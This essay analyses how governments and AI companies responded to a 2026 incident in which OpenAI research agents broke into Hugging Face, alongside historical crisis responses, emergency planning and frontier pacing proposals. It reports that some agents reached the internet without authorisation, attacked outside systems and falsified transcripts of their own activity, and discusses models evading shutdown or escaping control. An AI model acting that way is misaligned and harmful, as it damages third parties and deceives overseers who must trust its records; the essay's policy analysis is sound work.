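The way people describe a near miss can change how others react to it. In a later study with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more precautions when a description stressed that a disaster had almost happened than when it stressed that no disaster had happened. The people who write the first public account of an AI incident therefore have some influence over the reaction, and in July those people worked for the two companies.

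*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more pessimistic. It argues that a superintelligent system that wanted to escape would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. Officials may then learn a lesson that applies only to weaker systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

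The supplement gives COVID-19 as an example of a weak response, because the possibility that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The example is imperfect because the pandemic's origin was disputed, so it never met the condition that people agree on the cause. The supplement's notes also say that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work, though that was five years after the pandemic began.

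Its other example is a strong response aimed at the wrong target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government because some officials already wanted to, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares see an opportunity here as well as a danger, because politicians who had prepared could use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence, even if the system that caused it was nothing like a superintelligence.

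They also compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and redesign it, whereas AI developers tend to retrain a misbehaving model without knowing what went wrong inside it. The Hugging Face investigation only partly supports this. OpenAI reconstructed the agents' actions in detail, which is enough to fix a network but not to explain what in a model's training led it to attack.

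### What the forecasting study found

People who doubt that warning shots would work sometimes cite a finding that sceptics about AI risk barely change their minds when they imagine a severe incident. It comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an exercise from April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then said what their estimate would be if certain events happened by 2030.

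The table gives the median answers. If the events did not happen, the sceptics' median was 0.10% and the worried group's was 22–23%.

| Imagined event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two events, the second larger (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
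| The same two events (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |

In the two-event scenario, the first event kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage, and the second kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion.

The often-repeated rise from 0.10% to 0.25% is accurate, but it is for the single event. Some retellings give it for the deadlier pair, which moved the sceptics more. Their estimate rose thirteenfold when they had an hour to think about the pair. Even the smaller change multiplied their estimate by two and a half, and it looks tiny only because they started so low.

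The figures are also unstable. The worried group thought at first that the two escalating events would make catastrophe more likely, but after an hour on the question they thought the events would make it less likely. One member put the risk after such events at 90% and another put it at 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that there is little evidence that anyone makes this kind of conditional forecast well.

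The study did not include a question about what governments would do after a warning shot. A sceptic's risk estimate might barely change because the sceptic expects governments to respond well. One sceptic argued, on a related question, that people would probably strengthen their safeguards if they found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. An AI system that killed 10,000 people would also give ministers enough reason to regulate, even if they put the chance of human extinction at 0.25%.

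The worried group thought it 80% likely that the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the sceptics thought it 10% likely. Yet learning that the requirement had been introduced would not have changed either group's median estimate of the risk. Both groups thought an enforced six-month international pause very unlikely (5% and 3%, respectively).

One of the imagined events may already have happened. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that a developer would disable a system costing at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI stopped all use of its research prototype on 25 July 2026. If that counts as disabling it and the prototype cost at least $10 million, the sceptics' answers imply that their median should now be about 0.20%.

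### How quickly governments acted on earlier warnings

| Warning | Response | Time taken | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, in the American news from July 1962 | US drug law, October 1962 | 12 weeks | Strong: companies had to prove that a drug worked before selling it |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Two international conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Limited: a duty to notify other countries and arrangements for help |
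| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | Strong: double hulls for tankers and higher liability |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | Strong: binding cuts in the chemicals responsible |
| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | US law on credit freezes, May 2018 | 8 months | Weak: consumers could block access to their credit files for free |

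Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his opponents had stripped much of his drug bill by the time *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. Congress then restored many of the provisions and passed the bill without a dissenting vote.

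The drug law fits Kingdon's account well. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, did not address the problem with thalidomide, which was that it wasn't safe. But the law also ended a rule that let companies start selling a new drug if the FDA failed to object within a set period. Instead, they had to wait for approval.

After Chernobyl, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Governments then wrote one convention requiring countries to report such accidents promptly and another on emergency assistance. They could move fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and because the Soviet Union was a member. Neither convention set safety standards for reactors, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994.

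The Equifax breach changed little, and it resembles the Hugging Face incident more than the others do. Attackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. The public knew what had happened and which company had failed to prevent it. The chief executive resigned, congressional committees held hearings, and the company later agreed to pay at least $575 million. But Congress passed no general data security law in the next eight years, partly because its members couldn't agree on whether it should override state laws. The same disagreement now affects AI bills.

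In the cases with a strong response, people had usually done much of the work before the warning came. Congress had debated oil spill liability for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Governments had signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer two months before scientists announced the hole. These five cases can't be used to estimate the odds of a strong response, because people remember disasters that produced laws better than those that didn't.

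### What governments did after the Hugging Face incident

The US government took its most forceful action of 2026 before the break-in. In June it blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models and set up voluntary reviews under EO 14409. Both steps dealt with who could use powerful models, not with what happens during a developer's own tests. The table lists the main actions after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

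| Date | Action | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House | No, it is still a bill |
| 24 August | The European AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Yes, under a law from 2024 |
| September | Members of both parties in Congress start or revive AI bills after warnings from company insiders | No |
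| Late September | The United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | No, it is for governments |
| 28 September | Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails | Only if the court agrees |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| October | Britain promises UK AISI another £120 million | No |
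| 3 November | China's economic planning agency promises faster AI legislation | Not yet |
| 3 December | Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act in the Senate, and the White House announces dates for the accord | No |

Not all of this was a response to the incident. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, and two years earlier the European Union had set the date its enforcement powers would take effect. The incident gave the AI Office something to ask about, but the legal power to require answers already existed.

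Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on compulsory evaluations. Two of Hawley's fellow Republicans, Rand Paul and Ted Cruz, objected to AI legislation, and the Senate had passed none of the safety bills by early December. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, but a single objection forces its supporters to use a slower process that takes up debating time and usually requires 60 votes.

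Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had also been negotiating a bill of his own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Both said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he still wanted to move forward and was frustrated that they had no agreed text. The committee could not consider a bill until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. The report appeared on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord, so the accord can't have caused the talks to stall, but it may have made restarting them seem less urgent.

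California's Executive Order N-9-26 only calls for state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. A governor can't amend a statute by order, so the law's definition of a critical safety incident stays the same until the legislature changes it.

Abroad, Britain gave its testers more money but no power to delay a release. China had not yet made its November promise law. The European requests were the only new demands in the table that a developer could not legally ignore.

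### The terms of the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The accord's four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

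For nine weeks the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published the resulting deadlines that evening in a statement on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
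| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

Stan points out that no date has been set for auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair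 because each company hires its own auditor.

The promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it fined Facebook for breaking an earlier commitment on privacy. A developer that announced an audit and never carried it out might face a similar case. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss commissioners who displease him.

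The accord addresses the right subject, because the July break-in began inside OpenAI's own systems and internal controls are meant to prevent that kind of failure. But an internal safety monitoring team would probably have added little. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and the tests continued. An auditor would have helped only by learning of those sightings and persuading someone to stop the tests.

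### Whether the response was decisive

A government's response is better judged by whether it would have changed what OpenAI did in May and June, even against OpenAI's wishes, than by the number of bills and speeches. A measure meets this test only if it is in force, binds unwilling developers and covers their internal tests.

| Measure | Binds an unwilling developer? | Reaches internal tests? | In force in early December 2026? |
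|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Yes | Yes, but no deadline has arrived |
| European requests for information | Yes | Lawyers disagree | Yes |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | No | Only through a later change to SB 53 | Yes, as an instruction to state agencies |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes | No, it is a discussion draft |

None of them passes. The European requests come closest, but they compel a company to explain what happened, not to work differently.

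Someone who expects little from governments can therefore point to a warning that was about as clear as a warning can be without causing harm. Two companies confirmed it, outside specialists investigated it, and newspapers covered it for months. Polls showed that large majorities favoured regulation. Congress still passed nothing, and the president chose a voluntary agreement. Officials could also tell voters they had dealt with the problem, which is one way Kingdon's policy windows close.

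One could reply that 138 days, the time from OpenAI's disclosure to 6 December, is very short for a legislature, especially in an election year. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the ozone treaty took longer. Meanwhile, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme has shifted a long way. The administration began by revoking Biden's reporting rules but now asks companies to hire outside auditors. OpenAI wants a stronger version of a California law it once opposed. All three serious bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, and one would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

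The patient view is right about the debate, though the incident was not the only cause of the shift. Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed the White House in April, and company insiders issued their warnings in September. Shifts in opinion can also reverse, as when concern about COVID-19 split along party lines within months. The pending AI bills lapse on 3 January.

Governments can pass some binding laws within 138 days. By the same point after *The Washington Post* reported on thalidomide, the new drug law had been in place for seven weeks. The Chernobyl conventions took slightly longer, at 153 days, but they required agreement between Cold War opponents. In both cases people had prepared proposals in advance, but so had supporters of AI regulation. LawAI had drafted a broader reporting duty that would have been a modest first step, but neither Congress nor California had enacted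 it.

So far, the sceptics of warning shots have the better case. The incident has changed political debate much more than it has changed developers' legal obligations. That judgement should change if the new Congress imposes a binding duty that covers internal tests. December 2027 is a reasonable date to check, because Congress will by then have had as long as it took to act after the *Exxon Valdez*.

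## How institutions fail during a crisis

A government can have the will, legal powers and experts to act on a danger and still break down in an emergency. From outside, this looks much like unwillingness, because in both cases help arrives late or not at all. But public pressure, the usual remedy for unwillingness, does little to fix a breakdown and can make it worse.

Hurricane Katrina killed about 1,400 people on the US Gulf Coast in 2005, and the breakdown in the government's response is well documented. In its official report, *A Failure of Initiative*, a House of Representatives select committee found failures at every level of government. The committee still believed that everyone involved was trying to save lives, and that "their best just wasn't good enough".

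Five mechanisms account for much of what goes wrong in such cases.

- Overload: work arrives faster than people can deal with it.
- Unclear command: nobody knows who decides, or several people think they do.
- Loss of communications: those who decide can't reach those who see what is happening.
- Narrowing of attention: people under threat consider less information and fewer options.
- Suppression of bad news: someone who knows how bad things are keeps it quiet.

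Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) that individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands, and fall back on what they have practised most. According to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, these habits can work well in a familiar emergency but often do damage when the threat is large and new.

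The theory is less secure than its popularity suggests. Staw and his colleagues assembled it from earlier studies and collected no new data. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of later work and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions. They still needed to establish which kinds of threat make people rigid.

### The American test kits of 2020

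In January 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, began developing a test for the new coronavirus. It had two emergency plans, a draft framework for escalating a response and an "All-Hazards Plan" for running a response across the whole agency. Neither covered making a test kit, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The CDC told the inspectors that it wasn't used to emergencies in which the response depended on developing a test kit.

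The CDC gave the job of developing its COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of no more than about $300,000 a year. Its lead scientist asked for some 20 extra people and got about 13, some of them part-time. A second laboratory, short of space, made both the test's ingredients and the viral material for checking them, although it normally kept the two apart to prevent contamination. Staff used about four versions of the quality control procedures. The CDC shipped kits before it had finished checking them, and some laboratories couldn't get them to work. CDC scientists later blamed contamination and a possible design flaw.

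The CDC had enough political will to produce a test. Staff described daily pressure from all levels of the agency's leadership to "make it happen". Managers constantly asked when the test would be ready, but nobody above the lead scientist supervised how the team was making it. When the CDC began an agency-wide emergency response on 21 January, a new laboratory task force only passed progress updates between the scientists and the leadership. More pressure would have given the team further reason to skip checks.

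Threat rigidity explains only part of this. The lead scientist did start from the influenza laboratory's familiar procedures, which didn't fully fit a coronavirus. But an understaffed team with too little space might have made the same mistakes without feeling threatened.

The CDC distributed a working kit by 28 February, seven weeks after China published the virus's genetic sequence. That was quick for a new test, but the delay did harm because the country had depended on one design from one agency. South Korean officials had asked more than 20 companies to develop tests in late January and approved the first about a week later.

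### Command and communications during Katrina

Under the US National Response Plan of 2004, local and state governments identified what they needed and asked Washington for it. The plan therefore assumed that local governments would still be able to ask. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina wrecked every public building in Waveland, Mississippi, and destroyed the city's emergency supplies, including a reserve stored ten miles to the north. New Orleans abandoned its emergency centre when City Hall and its generator flooded.

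The plan did have an annex that let the federal government send help without waiting for requests, but the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, chose not to invoke it. A single disaster can therefore involve both breakdowns and decisions not to act.

Louisiana's emergency centre survived the storm but was overloaded. About 200 people crowded into a main room meant for 50, and technicians had to add two computer servers during the response.

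Failed telephone service was not the only problem after Hurricane Katrina. At the Superdome, the stadium where thousands of people took shelter, police and National Guard officers could talk face to face. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that the senior police officer later said the Guard had been in charge, while Guard officers said the police had. A federal official who arrived two days after the storm found "nobody in charge". The White House received conflicting damage reports and discounted information that turned out to be accurate.

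Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, did better with modest preparations. It had put its emergency centre in an old cement-walled incinerator, with the command room and generator on upper floors. The centre lost communications at first and later ran short of fuel, but it kept working.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The government had planned to direct any response from an off-site centre about five kilometres from the plant. Operators expected to restore electricity quickly or borrow it from a neighbouring reactor. Since 1990, official guidelines had exempted designers from considering a long power failure.

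Both plans assumed the damage would be limited. The tsunami disabled several reactors' power supplies at once, so there was little power for one reactor to borrow from another. The off-site centre also lost power and communications. It had no filters to keep out radiation, and staff abandoned it within days.

During the Fukushima nuclear accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan's office began directing the response itself, much as threat-rigidity theory would predict. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* criticised the ambiguous division of responsibilities between his office, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. On the evening of 12 March, TEPCO's representative at the prime minister's office told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because Kan had not yet approved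 it. Yoshida pretended to agree during a video conference and told his staff to keep pumping. He was right, but a system is badly designed if cooling a reactor depends on a manager disobeying orders.

Two days later TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, sent an official a warning during a press conference not to use the word "meltdown". Fuel in three reactors melted, but the company didn't acknowledge a meltdown until May, and Shimizu's instruction became public only in 2016. The government depended on TEPCO for most of its information about the reactors, just as a government would depend on a frontier developer during an AI emergency.

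### Why vaccine development went better

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed the CDC's weaknesses, but vaccine development was one of the best emergency responses on record. US regulators first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after China published the virus's genetic sequence. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, took about four years.

COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because government scientists had spent years studying vaccines against MERS, a related disease, and knew how to stabilise the protein that a vaccine had to imitate. The way officials organised the programme also mattered. Operation Warp Speed, the US effort, backed six vaccines using three technologies and paid for large-scale production before anyone knew which would work. Unlike the CDC, which had risked the quality of its test to save time, the programme risked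 money and still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

Backing several candidates also meant that no single failure could stop the programme. Suppose each vaccine had an independent 30% chance of being ready within a year. A government that backed six would then have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of having at least one ready. In fact, regulators had authorised three of the six by the end of February 2021.

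The programme's success in developing vaccines didn't carry over to administering them. Officials had left much of that work to states and hospitals, and by the end of 2020 about 3 million Americans had received a first dose, against a target of 20 million. The developers also had months to work in undamaged laboratories, and responders to a fast-moving AI incident might not.

According to the Select Committee, states sent help after Hurricane Katrina in record time under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement to lend one another people and equipment. The compact's rules let states expand or adapt that help to fit the disaster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an interagency task force helped laboratories introduce tests, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics Helped Labs* (2022).

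### The surge in breach reports in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, faced a sudden surge in reports. The table uses monthly counts for leaks of personal data through unauthorised access, taken from the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
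|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 24% |

Businesses had filed 1,256 such reports in the whole previous financial year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The last column of the table suggests that more victims were reporting before they knew how much they had lost.

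A short surge in reports can create a backlog that lasts for months. Suppose an office can examine 12 reports a day, slightly more than arrived daily in September. At October's rate, its backlog would grow by 40 a day and reach 640 after 16 days. If reports then fell back to September's level, the office could clear only two old cases a day and would need about 320 days to catch up. The capacity figure is invented, but any office that normally runs close to its limit has the same problem.

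Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that the governing party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". At the end of October the government promised a package of emergency measures.

No published figure shows how many of the attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, describes many of them as powered by AI tools, but the commission's table has no category for AI. At September's pace, there would have been about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October. There were 830, so about 670 need further explanation. AI may account for many of those, but so may double counting. When a contractor holds a client's data, both may report the same break-in, and a contractor can have many clients. In December, the site also published a report titled *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).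 The 830 reports therefore represent fewer than 830 attacks.

British and American agencies have seen a similar trend. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. These warnings are credible because both agencies investigate attacks, but they don't show how many of Japan's breaches involved AI.

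### When the emergency damages the response

On 12 March 2011, an explosion at one Fukushima reactor damaged the cables that workers had just laid to restore power to another. An AI emergency could disrupt the response to it in a similar way, because responders would be using the same kinds of computer systems that were under attack.

Agents inside a government network could read or block responders' messages. They could also corrupt the evidence, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did when they falsified transcripts of their own activity. Defenders increasingly use AI models to find and repair security flaws, so an order to switch off a dangerous model might also disable some of the tools they need to contain it.

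Many emergency plans assume that unaffected places can help the affected one. After Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana could borrow people from other states because the storm had not struck most of them. An AI failure could affect many places at once, because developers build their models in similar ways and many organisations use the same few models. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a technique for defeating one developer's safeguards might work on similar systems elsewhere before any company had finished its review.

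Suppose each of ten regions has a 5% chance of an emergency in a given week. If the emergencies are independent, the chance of three or more in the same week is about 1.2%, so a national team that can handle two at once will nearly always be enough. If all ten regions depend on the same flawed model, there could instead be a 5% chance that they all need the team at once.

Plans for an AI emergency need to specify which services to restore first and who may act locally when cut off from headquarters. Responders need printed copies of the plan and a way to communicate without the affected network. Mehta suggests standing groups for each type of threat, with prepared playbooks, so that it is clear beforehand who is responsible for each incident. This would help clarify who is in command, but one group would still have to handle a wave of similar attacks.

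### Plans and exercises for AI emergencies

Government preparations so far have mostly treated AI emergencies as a branch of cybersecurity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft guide to sharing information, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes. The agency published the guide in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI plan called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and EO 14409 later created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes the plan's measures as voluntary. Voluntary sharing helps when companies want to cooperate, but it wouldn't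 compel a company that behaved as TEPCO did to disclose bad news.

China's preparations rely more on compulsion. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China's rules on registering and assessing public AI services give it a foundation for emergency preparedness. Officials can use the register to find out whom to call, but the assessments cover matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values", so officials would learn little from them about how to contain a model that has escaped.

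Research organisations have rehearsed more extreme events. RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities). Participants act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Participants playing different agencies had to respond in real time as further reports came in of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough. This simulation is closer to a real emergency than a plan for one incident at a time.

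Both exercises focus on what senior officials should decide. The CDC's leaders had decided to make a test, but the failure occurred in a laboratory several levels below them. An exercise that ends when the president's advisers agree to isolate a data centre can't show whether anyone knows how to do it, or which hospitals would lose services they need.

The people who would carry out such a decision also have little written guidance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to examine how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommended stronger safety cultures and systems designed to be secure from the start. But Gruetzemacher wrote in May 2026 that there was still very little work on what to do once an AI system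 was operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat and preparing institutions to withstand it.

Training can also counter the narrowing of attention. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods such as crew resource management, which airlines use to teach junior crew to challenge the captain, and captains to listen. The on-call staff who saw no need to stop OpenAI's test on 27 June might have benefited from similar training.

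Emergency exercises help only if somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. When Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later, they had not finished acting on the lessons.

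## Measures meant to work without reliable government action

Governments may ignore a warning about AI, or try to act on it and fail, so several proposals rely less on the state. Companies could slow AI development voluntarily, private auditors could check them, or researchers could find safer ways to build models. Most of these measures still need the state to some degree. For example, an auditor's access usually depends on a contract, which offers little protection without a court to enforce it.

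The table lists what each measure still needs from three parts of the state. One part can fail while the others still work, so an injured person can sue a developer even when the president opposes regulation.

| Measure | Legislature | Courts | Agencies and ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Nothing | Needed only if someone sues over a false promise | Nothing |
| Agreements between companies | Perhaps an exemption from competition law | Decide whether the agreement is legal | Competition authorities have to tolerate it |
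| Outside audits | A law, if audits are to be compulsory | Enforce the auditor's contract | Someone with the power to act on a bad finding |
| Private regulators | Creates the scheme and its rewards | Make lawsuits a real threat | License and check the private regulators |
| Liability and insurance | Leaves liability in place; can make insurance compulsory | Decide disputed claims | Very little |
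| Whistleblower protection | Forbids retaliation | Compensate or reinstate employees | Useful for receiving reports, but journalists can do it too |
| Automatic triggers | Writes the trigger into law, if it is to bind anyone | Hear challenges | Take the measurements and refrain from suspending the trigger |
| Technical safety work | Perhaps a law requiring companies to use the results | Nothing | Funding helps |

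### Anthropic's pledges and pauses

Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policies, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced the pause commitments with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, as Mehta notes. Nathan Calvin of Encode included the change in a list of nine criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

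No outsider had to approve the change. A company can withdraw a unilateral promise as easily as make one, and it has the most reason to do so when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

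Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, using the models Anthropic already has. If the new model would make research 7% faster, the work done in 42 days without it would have taken about 39 days with it (42/1.07), so researchers lose less than three days. If the new model made research 50% faster, they would lose 14 days, so the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by longer once AI does more of the research.

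Competitors limit the benefit further. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead and stopped everything for six weeks, a rival would reach the same capability after three weeks. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Fudan University's summary of a report on pausing, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind commercially without achieving its broader safety aims.

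Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It will wait 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on when superintelligence arrives, and Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

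| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The later milestones slip by more than the wait because a delay to one model also slows work on the next. These figures assume that the wait applies to every new model throughout the period. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

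One company's restraint can have other benefits. Better security could prevent the theft of a model's weights, which is irreversible. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer waits. The wait also gives legislators an example of a working rule, with evidence of how much it burdens a company.

But outsiders need to know that the restraint is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

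Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Even if Amodei is sincere, the company still decides when caution has become too expensive.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A joint slowdown would keep rivals from overtaking a cautious company. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But each company does better by continuing while the others stop. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the people best placed to arrange a private agreement, describe this pressure and ask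 the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown.

The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For *N* pieces,

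perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. It takes few resources to compute, gives a single number and doesn't run out of hard questions as an exam does.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could double a model's perplexity without changing the underlying model by adding noise that halved the probability assigned to every correct piece of text.

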